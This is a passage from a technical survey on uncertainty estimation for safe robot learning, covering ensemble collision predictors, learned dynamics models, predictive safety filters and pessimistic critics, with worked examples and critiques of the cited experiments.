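One is that the networks' inputs for these pedestrians resembled the training data. A cooperative pedestrian who is still far away also walks in a straight line, and the networks receive only positions, velocities and sizes, which don't show whether the person will give way. Suppose 1,000 training encounters begin the same way, and the pedestrian steps aside in nearly all of them, so that only 10 end in a collision. All five networks will then predict a risk of about 1%. If the next pedestrian never steps aside, the true risk might be 60%, but all five will still predict about 1%, because the training data determine that value very well. Adding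 networks or more data from cooperative pedestrians would not help.

Lütjens and colleagues put this more favourably and say that the model may generalise well enough to handle such pedestrians. If so, collisions should have stayed rare in this test, but the team reports only the uncertainty. An engineer could also check the explanation, because it implies that uncertainty should rise late in the encounter. By then a cooperative pedestrian would have turned, so an uncooperative one who is close by and still walking straight at the agent produces an unfamiliar sequence. The values in the table are averages over whole episodes, which would largely hide a rise in the last few steps.

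The other explanation is that dropout underestimates uncertainty, as Kahn and colleagues also note. But the same networks, with the same dropout, produced 2.3 to 6.6 times the normal variance when the observations were corrupted, so dropout does not always suppress the warning. It could still have masked a weaker signal.

Later evidence on dropout is mixed. Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared MC dropout with deep ensembles in simulated crowds. They estimated uncertainty about the robot's choice of action because they regard uncertainty about a collision probability as a poor substitute. Dropout was more sensitive to perturbed conditions, but partly because they used a higher dropout rate in testing than in training, which widens the spread of outputs. In the USB experiments described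 earlier, the ensemble was the better detector.

The evidence therefore favours the first explanation, though nobody in these studies ran the test that would decide between the two. That test would repeat the uncooperative-pedestrian experiment using an ensemble without dropout and plot the disagreement at each step. Disagreement should stay low until the pedestrian fails to turn if the inputs are the problem, but rise earlier if dropout is.

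Distinguishing the corrupted observations from the uncooperative pedestrians also helps to interpret the driving studies. Masking a sensor changes the networks' inputs, while a pedestrian who will not give way makes familiar inputs lead to different outcomes.

### Unfamiliar vehicles

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) trains an agent to decide when a simulated truck should change lanes, accelerate or brake on a one-way highway with three lanes. The agent uses ten networks with randomised prior functions and takes the action with the highest average value among those whose uncertainty is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the truck stays in its lane and brakes hard.

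The networks estimate total future reward, which combines safety with speed and comfort. Lütjens and colleagues had already objected to this kind of design in 2018 because its uncertainty reflects several objectives rather than collision risk alone.

Hoel and colleagues measured uncertainty with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In familiar traffic it settled at about 0.01 for the chosen actions, so they set the threshold at 0.02. They then put the truck in three situations that were not in the training.

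- With an oncoming vehicle, the uncertainty was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold.
- With a stopped vehicle ahead and slower traffic blocking the next lane, it passed the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within the sensor range of 200 m. The truck was travelling at 25 m/s and needed about 80 m to stop, so it stopped in time.
- With a car approaching from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s, it was above 0.025 for a lane change but about 0.015 for staying in the lane and braking gently, so the truck waited for the car to pass.

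In the last two situations, the average of the ten networks favoured the action that would have caused the crash, and only the disagreement among the networks prevented the crash. An ordinary single-network agent crashed in both. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't provide a collision rate. The margin for the speeding car was also narrow, and a threshold of 0.03 would have let the truck change lanes.

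In a companion study, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained a car to cross intersections where the other vehicles drove at 8 to 12 m/s. The uncertainty of the chosen actions was below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so they set the threshold at 0.2. The agent still had occasional collisions in 100 test episodes with ordinary traffic, and applying the threshold eliminated them. The researchers attribute these collisions to situations that were so rare in training that the networks never converged there. They then gradually raised the other vehicles' speed to 20 m/s. The threshold prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the agent's uncertainty exceeded it more often as the traffic became faster.

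These results are encouraging, but the study had no equivalent of the constant-penalty control. When the threshold rules out every action, the car gives way and can brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the limit for its ordinary actions. This stronger braking may have prevented some of the collisions. To measure its share, one could give a car the same emergency braking but trigger it equally often at random.

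Dividing by the mean also makes the threshold stricter for actions with low average values. If the ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient is 0.11 for an action with an average value of 0.9 and 0.33 for one with an average value of 0.3. The agent would reject the second action even though the networks disagree by the same amount. In the intersection task, a collision earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so a low average can mean that the networks expect collisions. The threshold may therefore partly detect known danger. This weakens the case that it detects ignorance, though it doesn't make the car less safe.

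All the new situations in the two studies were visible in the inputs, because the networks receive the speed of every nearby vehicle and 0, 20 and 55 m/s were outside the training ranges. A case like the missed pedestrians would be easy to test at the intersection. During training, a quarter of the vehicles stopped there and the rest drove on. If none stopped during testing and all drove at ordinary speeds, the approach would look normal but the risk of crossing would change.

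### Unfamiliar roads

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas et al., 2020) studies cars that learn by imitation. Each network in the ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given plan in the current scene, so it scores plans but is not strictly a safety critic. The paper measures uncertainty as the variance of the log-likelihoods across the ensemble.

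Robust imitative planning uses disagreement among networks to choose a plan as well as to raise an alarm. Suppose three networks score a swerve to the left at −1, −9 and −8, and all score staying in the lane at −3. A car that relied on the first network alone would swerve. A planner that judges each plan by its lowest score compares −9 with −3 and stays in the lane, and one that uses the average score (−6 against −3) makes the same choice.

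Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them on road layouts not found in that town. The table shows the percentage of journeys that reached the destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
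| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The planner in the second row has several networks but scores each plan by the most favourable one. On roundabouts it did worse than a planner with a single network, so having several networks is not enough by itself. Scoring plans by the average did about as well as using the lowest score, given standard errors of 5 to 23 points for these two planners. Some of the gain may therefore come from averaging out the errors of individual networks rather than from caution. Even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout journeys.

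The road shape was the novel element here. One comparison method received the simulator's exact state instead of sensor data, which ruled out perception errors, but it still completed none of the roundabout journeys.

For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found that the ensemble's variance was useful for predicting crashes, but the likelihood from a single network was not. In some cases, the car detected that the scene was unfamiliar but still had no good plan. They therefore added a version in which an expert driver takes over when the variance exceeds a threshold, and the system then trains on what the driver does. Its success rate rose as it collected more demonstrations, but it needs many of them, and new training can erase old skills.

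In an appendix, Filos and colleagues tested replacing the free search for a plan with a choice among 64 fixed trajectories. This was about 20 times faster and made no difference on familiar roads, but the fixed set was no longer useful on unfamiliar roads. The result matters for the other designs in this section because Kahn and colleagues' car has 49 fixed manoeuvres and Lütjens and colleagues' agent has 11. Even a perfectly accurate uncertainty estimate can only help such a robot if one of its fixed manoeuvres is safe.

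### Collision prediction since 2025

The basic design from 2017 is still in use. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes a drone whose collision-prediction ensemble scores a fixed set of manoeuvres from the current sensor data. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own state are common under trees, where there is no GPS signal, so the drone alters the estimate slightly in several chosen ways, runs the prediction for each version and combines the results. Comparing networks would not reveal these errors, because every network would receive the same wrong estimate. The developers also enlarged the safety margin around obstacles during training, so that near misses count against a manoeuvre too.

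Other recent systems measure uncertainty about where people will go, and leave the collision risk to a planner. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses three networks to predict pedestrians' paths. It evaluates the method on two datasets of recorded pedestrians and in live laboratory trials with people whose movements were unlike the training data. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) has each network output a probability distribution, so the robot can account for chance as well as disagreement between the networks.

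A robot that predicts paths can detect its error about the uncooperative pedestrian during the encounter. Lütjens and colleagues' agent receives its collision label only after an encounter ends, but a predicted path can prove wrong at the next time step, 0.4 seconds later in the planner with three networks. The robot can then treat the error as a warning, even if the networks agreed.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which draws a region around each predicted position and sizes it from past errors to contain the true position at a chosen rate. The robot adjusts the size while moving, so the region grows when a person departs from the prediction. In crowds like those in training, the robot completed 97.76% of its runs and collided in 2.24%, compared with 97.28% and 2.72% for GenSafeNav. The gain is small and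 the compared methods already nearly solve this task, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works in unfamiliar crowds. The method also needs to observe some errors before it can respond, which may be too late if the first error occurs at close range.

The largest reported gain comes from a method that does not learn its uncertainty. *ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026) represents the robot and every other moving object as a tube through space and time. Each tube covers the positions the object could occupy, given stated bounds or a Gaussian distribution for its position and velocity. The planner looks for a path on which the robot's tube does not meet any other. It checks the whole period at once, so it can't miss a collision between two sampled moments. When the objects did not move as the prediction model assumed, the robot reached its goal in every run, compared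 with 65% of runs for the best alternative. The method also ran in real time on a physical robot.

Of these tests, this one is closest to the case that Lütjens and colleagues' ensemble missed, because the tube doesn't depend on whether the other party gives way. But if the stated uncertainty is too small, a person can step outside the tube, and if it is too large, the tubes in a dense crowd can leave the robot no path.

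## Uncertainty in learned dynamics models for safe planning

A robot can check the prediction of any learned dynamics model one time step later, when it observes the actual next state. That state is also the training label, so every step supplies a label, including the many steps in which nothing goes wrong. Unlike temporal-difference targets, these labels do not contain the model's own errors.

Many researchers estimate uncertainty in the dynamics model and derive the risk from it. A planner uses the model to simulate a sequence of actions and checks every predicted state against an explicit rule, such as a limit on how far a pole may lean. An engineer can change the rule without retraining the model. But the risk estimate depends on a chain of predictions, each starting from the previous one, which may already be wrong.

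### Probabilistic ensembles and trajectory sampling

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, set out a design that several later methods reuse. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) trains five networks by bootstrapping. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. If the state has a single dimension, the training loss for a recorded next state s′ is

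(μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ²

A small variance increases the penalty for errors, and the log term penalizes a large variance. If a network's squared error in some situation averages 4, the loss is lowest at σ² = 4. The variance therefore estimates the noise in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty). The differences between the five means estimate epistemic uncertainty. However, Chua and colleagues warn that a network's variance is arbitrary on OOD inputs.

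To evaluate a plan, PETS makes many copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from one network's prediction. The TS1 version draws a new network for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network for the whole plan.

The choice between TS1 and TS∞ matters for safety. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes for five steps. One network predicts that each step removes 2 m/s, and another predicts only 1 m/s, as on a wet road. With TS∞, half of the particles are still moving at 5 m/s at the end. With TS1, a particle ends at 5 m/s only if it draws the wet-road network at all five steps, which has a probability of 1 in 32. A road stays wet or dry from one step to the next, so TS∞ better represents uncertainty about its condition. Chua and colleagues also argue that TS∞ suits dynamics that don't change over time. TS∞ also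 separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because particles that share a network differ only through noise.

The planner executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one standard algorithm without a dynamics model and 125 times fewer than another. These results measure learning speed. PETS maximises the average predicted reward and has no separate safety constraint.

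### How small errors grow

Suppose a robot's simulated and real positions differ by 1 cm, and each step multiplies the difference by a growth factor. The model also makes a new error at each step. The table shows how a single error changes over ten steps, and how ten errors of 1 cm accumulate if they all point in the same direction.

| Growth factor | One error, ten steps later | A new error at each of ten steps |
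|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 cm | 6.5 cm |
| 1.0 | 1.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| 1.1 | 2.6 cm | 15.9 cm |
| 1.2 | 6.2 cm | 26.0 cm |

A pole balanced on a cart has a growth factor above 1, because a small lean turns into a larger one. Feedback that corrects the lean can bring the factor below 1. For a fixed sequence of actions on an unstable system, even a very accurate model becomes unreliable after enough steps.

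*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) presents SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimization), which starts each simulation from a recorded real state and runs an ensemble of learned dynamics models for a short horizon of H steps. It then trains the policy and a critic on real and simulated data together.

With such a short horizon, the penalty for failure has to outweigh any reward collected on the way to it. After each episode, the algorithm recalculates the penalty C from the smallest and largest rewards observed, r_min and r_max. A simple argument shows why these two numbers are enough. Suppose a policy that is heading for failure earns r_max for H steps and −C at every step after that. With a discount factor γ, it scores worse than a safe policy that always earns r_min if

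C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. But the penalty affects the simulated data only if the model predicts the failure, so increasing C has no effect when the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome.

### Plans that exploit the model

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the predictions contain errors, the search favours plans that those errors make look good. This is known as model exploitation.

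Suppose that every available plan would take a drone 10 cm into an obstacle, and that the planner accepts any plan with a predicted clearance of at least 20 cm. The model's errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and are independent between plans. The planner accepts a plan only if the model overestimates its clearance by at least 30 cm, which happens for about one plan in 740. The chance of accepting at least one plan is about 1% if the planner tries ten plans and 74% if it tries 1,000. Searching more plans therefore makes the planner more dangerous, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

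A low average error is not enough for safe planning, because a search tends to find the plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. The uncertainty estimate has to be high for those plans.

### Penalties and worst cases, 2019 to 2022

Suppose five networks predict that a plan's smallest distance from a wall will be 40, 42, 38, 41 and 9 cm, and the minimum allowed is 20 cm. The mean is 34 cm, so a planner that uses only the mean accepts the plan. Subtracting one standard deviation (12.6 cm) leaves 21.4 cm, which still passes, but subtracting two leaves 8.9 cm, which fails. A planner that uses the worst prediction, 9 cm, also rejects the plan.

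Several methods add uncertainty to the cost of a plan. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* (2019) uses the variance across dropout runs of a dynamics model as an extra cost for a driving policy. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, added a similar penalty to PETS. Their planner maximises

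total predicted reward − β·ω

where ω is the variance of the predicted states across particles and β sets its weight. Variance normally grows with the number of steps, so they first divide it by the average variance that earlier simulations had at the same step. Otherwise the penalty would mostly reflect how far ahead a prediction looks.

The experiment tested the planner on a simulated cart with a pole, after removing all training data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. The penalty reduced the time the pole spent in the removed region, but the agent also earned less reward. The experiment used three random seeds and kept the models fixed after training. The removed region was not itself dangerous, so the experiment measured only how well the agent avoided unfamiliar states. A penalty of this kind cannot guarantee avoidance, because a large enough reward can outweigh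 it.

The weight β is hard to choose in advance. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents CAP, with a proof that a sufficiently conservative penalty guarantees safety. In practice such a penalty can rule out useful behaviour, so CAP adjusts it using feedback from the environment. The evaluation covers a small grid world and tasks with image inputs. The adjustment makes the method usable, but determining whether the penalty was too small requires experience in the real environment.

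Other methods plan for the worst case. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds on PETS, in which every particle has its own predicted reward. Radic Webster and Flach say the method can either plan for the worst return or penalise the probability of reaching a high-cost state. If 3 of 20 particles end in a crash, the average reward may hide them, but the second option still penalises the plan for its 15% crash probability. They also describe a planner by Liu and colleagues that learns to classify states as unsafe and optimises for the worst case over an ensemble of dynamics models. Adding networks to an ensemble can make its worst case more pessimistic but never less, though the worst case still excludes any hazard that none of the networks predicts.

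*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) presents LAMBDA, an algorithm that simulates sequences in a world model and estimates the reward and each safety cost separately, using optimistic estimates for reward and pessimistic ones for cost. Suppose the plausible models give a plan a reward between 80 and 120 and a cost between 10 and 40, and the cost limit is 25. LAMBDA would count the reward as 120 and the cost as 40, and reject the plan. If the cost range were 5 to 20, the same uncertainty about reward would make the plan attractive. The agent therefore explores where reward might be high, as long as the pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. Pessimistic critics apply the same caution to cost without a dynamics model.

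### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks a proposed action by searching for a plan whose first action is as close to it as possible. The plan must respect the limits over the next N steps and end in a terminal set, a group of states in which a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If such a plan can start with the proposed action, the filter lets the action through unchanged. Earlier filters mostly relied on hand-built physical models or on Gaussian processes, which scale poorly with data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter that uses a probabilistic ensemble instead.

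Rather than a single predicted path, UPSi computes a tube that should contain every state the system could reach, given the noise. For a state with one dimension, their formula reduces to a simple rule. If the half-width of the tube is r, one step later it is

|F|·r + w + e

F is the growth factor, w bounds the noise in one step, and e bounds the error from treating the dynamics as locally linear. With r = 0 at the start, w = 1 cm and e = 0, this gives the last column of the table of growth factors. UPSi's full design uses feedback to pull the system back towards the centre of the tube, which lowers F. Reducing F from 1.2 to 0.9 would shrink the half-width after ten steps from 26.0 to 6.5 cm.

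The tube is only reliable where the model is. To prevent exploitation, the whole tube also has to stay within a region where the model is sufficiently certain. In one dimension, UPSi measures certainty as

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the networks' means)

and requires at least 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the task. At 0.9, the disagreement can have a standard deviation of at most a third of the noise. This limit is relative, so the filter tolerates larger model errors in a noisier environment.

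The ratio also depends on the networks' own noise estimates, and far from the training data these can take any value. If the disagreement has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, certainty is 0.2 and the filter rejects the state. But if every network mistakenly outputs a noise variance of 100, certainty rises to 0.96. UPSi reduces this danger in two ways. Its average of the noise estimates favours the smallest, so one inflated estimate has little effect. A large estimate also widens the tube, which makes a plan harder to accept.

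Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version of UPSi during training on three simulated tasks, with eight random seeds each. The simplified version's tube adds variances instead of widths, which assumes that noise partly cancels out from step to step. With a growth factor of 1 and w = 1 cm, the tube's half-width after ten steps is 3.2 cm instead of 10 cm. They also left out the feedback and checked certainty only along the centre of the tube. They state that these changes break the formal guarantees. They mainly compared the simplified version with XMPSC, a 2024 filter that also uses a probabilistic ensemble but has no certainty requirement.

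| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Half-width of the tube, in standard deviations | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Training steps with no feasible plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps with no feasible plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Time per decision in training, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10–26 s |

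UPSi had fewer constraint violations than XMPSC and achieved about the same reward as agents without a filter. The improvement was larger on the cartpole and the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues think this is because exploitation is worse in higher dimensions. That is plausible, but the two filters differ in more than the certainty requirement, and no experiment removed that requirement alone.

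The table also shows how much the tested filter differs from the one in the proof. On the pendulum, a half-width of 1.6 standard deviations leaves about 12% of a Gaussian distribution outside the tube in any one direction. When UPSi finds no plan, it continues with its last successful one, and when that runs out, it applies the policy's action unfiltered. On the drone, a decision takes at least 10 seconds, so the current version could not control a real drone.

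### A filter trained inside the model

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues avoid planning at every step by training the filter in advance. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three stages:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on the real data collected so far.
2. Train a safety filter in simulations that use this ensemble.
3. Train the control policy with the filter in place, and collect 40,000 more real steps.

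The new data enlarge the region in which the model is certain, so the next filter can allow more.

The filter blocks part of the range of possible actions. On a cart that accepts forces from −1 to 1, it outputs a number u in the same range. The sign of u gives the side it permits, and the size of u gives the share of the range it blocks. With u = 0.1, it blocks the leftmost 10% of forces. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the state is in both the safe region and the region where the model's uncertainty is low, and a penalty of 100 for leaving either region. A further penalty on large values of u discourages unnecessary blocking.

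The filter's own critic learns from temporal-difference targets, so it reintroduces the problem that a dynamics model was supposed to avoid, although plentiful simulated data make it less severe. The simulation also stops when uncertainty has built up over many steps, but the filter receives no penalty for that, so it learns to avoid sudden uncertainty more directly than a gradual loss of accuracy.

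Eisele and colleagues report that Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 in tests with ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to reach a goal near the end of its track without dropping its pole. In the other, a two-legged walker has to move forward without falling or jumping too high. The walker can't correct a jump in midair, so Dyna-SAuR's filter has to act early. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed.

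The 100-fold reduction depends on the comparison methods. PPO-Lagrangian only limits failures on average, DH-RL learns its filter by interacting directly with the task, and Infoprop-Dyna has no safety mechanism. None of them is a filter based on an uncertain dynamics model, as XMPSC and UPSi are, so the reduction does not measure progress over the closest alternatives. Infoprop-Dyna also earned more reward than any of the safe methods.

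Dyna-SAuR also needs 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4 million for the walker before it starts. The team collected these without safety constraints. They gave the other methods the same number of interactions and began counting failures afterwards. This makes the comparison fair, but a real robot would have to survive the initial collection too, and the walker's 4 million steps are as many as in 100 rounds of Dyna-SAuR's own training.

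Dyna-SAuR's ablation experiments, which remove one part of the method at a time, show that the design of the filter's output matters most. Without it, the method could not learn a reliable filter. No ablation removes the penalty for entering uncertain regions, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in failures is due to the uncertainty estimate. Kahn and colleagues addressed this kind of question in 2017 with a constant-penalty control, but Dyna-SAuR has no equivalent.

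### What the guarantees assume

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that UPSi's full tube contains every state the system can reach. The proof assumes that, wherever the ensemble counts as certain, no network underestimates the noise and the average prediction has no bias. It also assumes known bounds on how sharply the dynamics and the noise can vary. Proving that the filter will always find another safe plan requires further assumptions, including that the region where the ensemble counts as certain never shrinks.

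In a test on a simulated cartpole, with a model trained on 30,000 rollouts and the true values of the constants, all 100,000 runs stayed inside the tube. This confirms the mathematics in a case where the assumptions should hold, but an ensemble trained on limited data may not satisfy them. A state passes the certainty test when the ensemble's five networks agree, so if all five make the same wrong prediction, the state passes even though the assumption of no bias is false there.

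An engineer could test whether the assumptions hold for a particular ensemble by using recorded transitions that the networks did not train on. If 300 independent transitions all fall within their predicted ranges, the true rate of transitions outside their ranges is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Even a 1% error rate per step would give a 15-step plan a 14% chance of leaving its predicted range at least once, if errors were independent. The result would also apply only to transitions like the recorded ones, and a planner tends to choose transitions where the model is wrong.

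Recorded data can miss states that a planner might seek out. Eisele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the model with the simulator on a grid of states. They used 81 by 81 states in each of two slices of the cart's state space and tried 32 actions in every state. Wherever the model counted as certain, its error after one step was below 0.01. The model was also accurate in a much larger area, so the certainty threshold was cautious.

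However, the test covers only single steps, so it doesn't measure how errors accumulate. Over 100 steps, errors of 0.01 in the same direction would add up to 1 even without growing, and the pole fails at an angle of 0.42 radians, though errors rarely all have the same direction. The method is also hard to extend to the walker, whose state has 17 dimensions, because a grid with only ten points per dimension would contain 10^17 states.

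## Pessimistic critics: uncertainty as a penalty instead of an alarm

An alarm has to separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, but supporters of pessimistic critics think a robot can manage without that step. If the critic overestimates the risk of an unfamiliar action by a wide enough margin, the policy avoids the action, even though nothing has identified it as unfamiliar. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate as long as it exceeds the risk limit. If the limit is 10% and an action's true risk is 60%, an estimate of 15% protects the robot as well as an estimate of 60%.

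The approach also reflects that underestimating the risk of a dangerous action can break the robot, which is worse than losing some reward by overestimating the risk of a safe one.

### Three rules for combining critics

The most common rule for an ensemble is to add k standard deviations to the mean estimate, as Kahn and colleagues did with logits. Another rule is to use the highest estimate from any member.

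Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Computing it requires critics that predict a probability for every possible outcome. The algorithm pools the ensemble members' predictions with equal weight and averages the worst tenth of the pool.

These rules can favour different actions. Suppose five critics predict the damage to a rally car on a scale from 0 to 100. One option is a jump. The critics have all trained on many jumps, and each predicts a 12% chance of a rollover, with damage of 100, and an 88% chance of no damage. The other option is an unfamiliar muddy track, where four critics predict damage of exactly 1 and the fifth predicts 16.

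| Rule | Jump | Mud | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12 | 4 | Mud |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 12 | 10 | Mud |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 12 | 16 | Jump |
| Highest member | 12 | 16 | Jump |
| CVaR, worst tenth of the pool | 100 | 16 | Mud |

The standard deviation and the highest member depend only on each critic's average prediction. They penalise the mud because the critics disagree about it, but they don't account for the rare, severe rollovers behind the jump's average of 12. CVaR accounts for that severity, so it penalises randomness in the outcome as well as the critics' lack of knowledge.

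Engineers can tune k directly, whereas the highest estimate in an ensemble gets more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the estimates are Gaussian, the highest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50 is 2.2.

CVaR does not capture disagreement between critics that predict only failure or no failure, because the worst tenth of the pool then depends only on the average probability. For example, five critics that each predict a 5% risk give a CVaR of 50%, and so do four that predict 0% and one that predicts 25%.

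### Pessimism without an ensemble

Bharadhwaj and colleagues needed only one critic for the method they published in 2020. They started from conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that deliberately underestimates the reward of actions missing from its data, and reversed the sign so that the critic overestimates risk. Training minimises

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ · (Q − target)²

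The bracketed term pushes the estimates up for actions the policy favours and down for actions in the data, and α sets its strength. Suppose that in some state the policy chooses an action with probability π, and the action makes up a share β of those recorded there. If the critic can adjust each action separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = target + α · (π/β − 1)

With α = 0.05, the estimated risk of an action rises by 20 percentage points if the policy chooses it 20% of the time but it makes up only 4% of the data. The estimate does not change if the action makes up 20% of both the policy's choices and the data. If the policy chooses an action 10% of the time and it makes up 40% of the data, its estimated risk falls by almost 4 points. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the policy's actions, but it can still underestimate the risk of an individual action.

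This objective uses only states from the recorded data. The method therefore raises the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but it does not directly raise the estimates in states unlike any in the data.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. The bound falls as the average overestimate grows. To bring it below the chosen limit in the worst case, the overestimate must exceed

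2 · √(2δ) · γ / (1 − γ)

where δ limits the size of a policy update. With the paper's settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 28, but the critic's output can't exceed 1. An update that changes the risk by less than the worst case needs a smaller overestimate. The proof explains why pessimism helps, but at these settings it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its limit.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk. Failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods. One comparison method, which used an ensemble of 20 critics, also reached almost zero failures, but later in training.

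Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the agents failed quite often early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent with no earlier data has to fail a few times, however pessimistic its critic is.

Performance was nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, which suggests that the size of the overestimate matters less than the formula implies. This may be because the threshold for blocking actions is very strict. It equals (1 − γ) times the gap between the permitted and the recent failure rate. If the agent may fail in 5% of episodes and recently failed in 3%, the threshold is 0.0002 for γ = 0.99. When none of up to 100 sampled actions passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate, so only the ranking of the actions matters.

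### Driving by the worst outcomes

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used CVaR to train a small off-road car to drive fast. Each critic in its ensemble is distributional, meaning it outputs a probability for every range of total future reward. Reward depends on speed towards the next checkpoint, and a crash or rollover stops the car from earning more, so a possible failure appears as a small peak at the low end of the distribution. Because these critics combine speed and failure in one estimate, they are not safety critics in the strict sense.

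The policy maximises the average of the worst outcomes in the pool, known as the CVaR. Suppose one of ten critics gives a rollover a 50% probability and the other nine rule it out. The pooled probability is only 5%, which hardly changes the mean, but rollovers make up half of the worst tenth of outcomes. In a similar case from Stachowicz and Levine's simulation, only one critic predicted an approaching rollover, and the mean reward stayed high while the CVaR dropped immediately.

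They prove that the CVaR of the pool is at least as pessimistic as the average of the members' CVaRs. The two can be equal, as one of their counterexamples shows. Suppose one critic predicts a reward of 100 or 50 with equal probability, and another predicts 100 or −50. Their worst halves are 50 and −50, which average 0, and the worst half of the pool also averages 0. Pooling adds no caution here, even though the critics disagree by 100 about the worst half. In randomly generated distributions, the extra pessimism from pooling followed disagreement closely, but none of these distributions came from trained critics.

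RACER has two other safeguards. The car starts with a low speed limit, and the algorithm raises it only when this improves the worst outcomes. Training can also spread out the critics' predictions for actions beyond the limit, so that RACER is cautious there even if the critics would otherwise agree.

In tests with a real one-tenth-scale car, a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) had four failures during training, two of them above 2 m/s. RACER had two failures, neither above 2 m/s, and reached an average speed of 3.32 m/s, compared with 2.92 m/s for SAC. Counts this small could easily differ by chance. The simulations are better evidence because each method had five runs of 250,000 steps. The table gives the average number of failures per run.

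| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Two-legged runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| Safety critic that blocks actions | 245 | 265 | 63 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 152 | 26 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |

RACER was also faster than SAC on all three tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend training the blocking critic on earlier unsafe data, but Stachowicz and Levine had none, so the critic was at a disadvantage.

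Removing epistemic uncertainty from RACER increased failures by 65% to 109%. But on the two driving tasks, the version without it achieved about three quarters of RACER's improvement over SAC. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding random bad outcomes that a critic could predict and from raising the speed limit gradually. Like the constant-penalty control on Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor, this ablation shows how much of the caution depends on uncertainty.

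### When every action looks dangerous

In RACER, optimising for the worst tenth of outcomes gave a faster and safer car than optimising for the mean. Performance fell sharply with more pessimism, when the policy was optimised for only the worst twentieth of outcomes or less.

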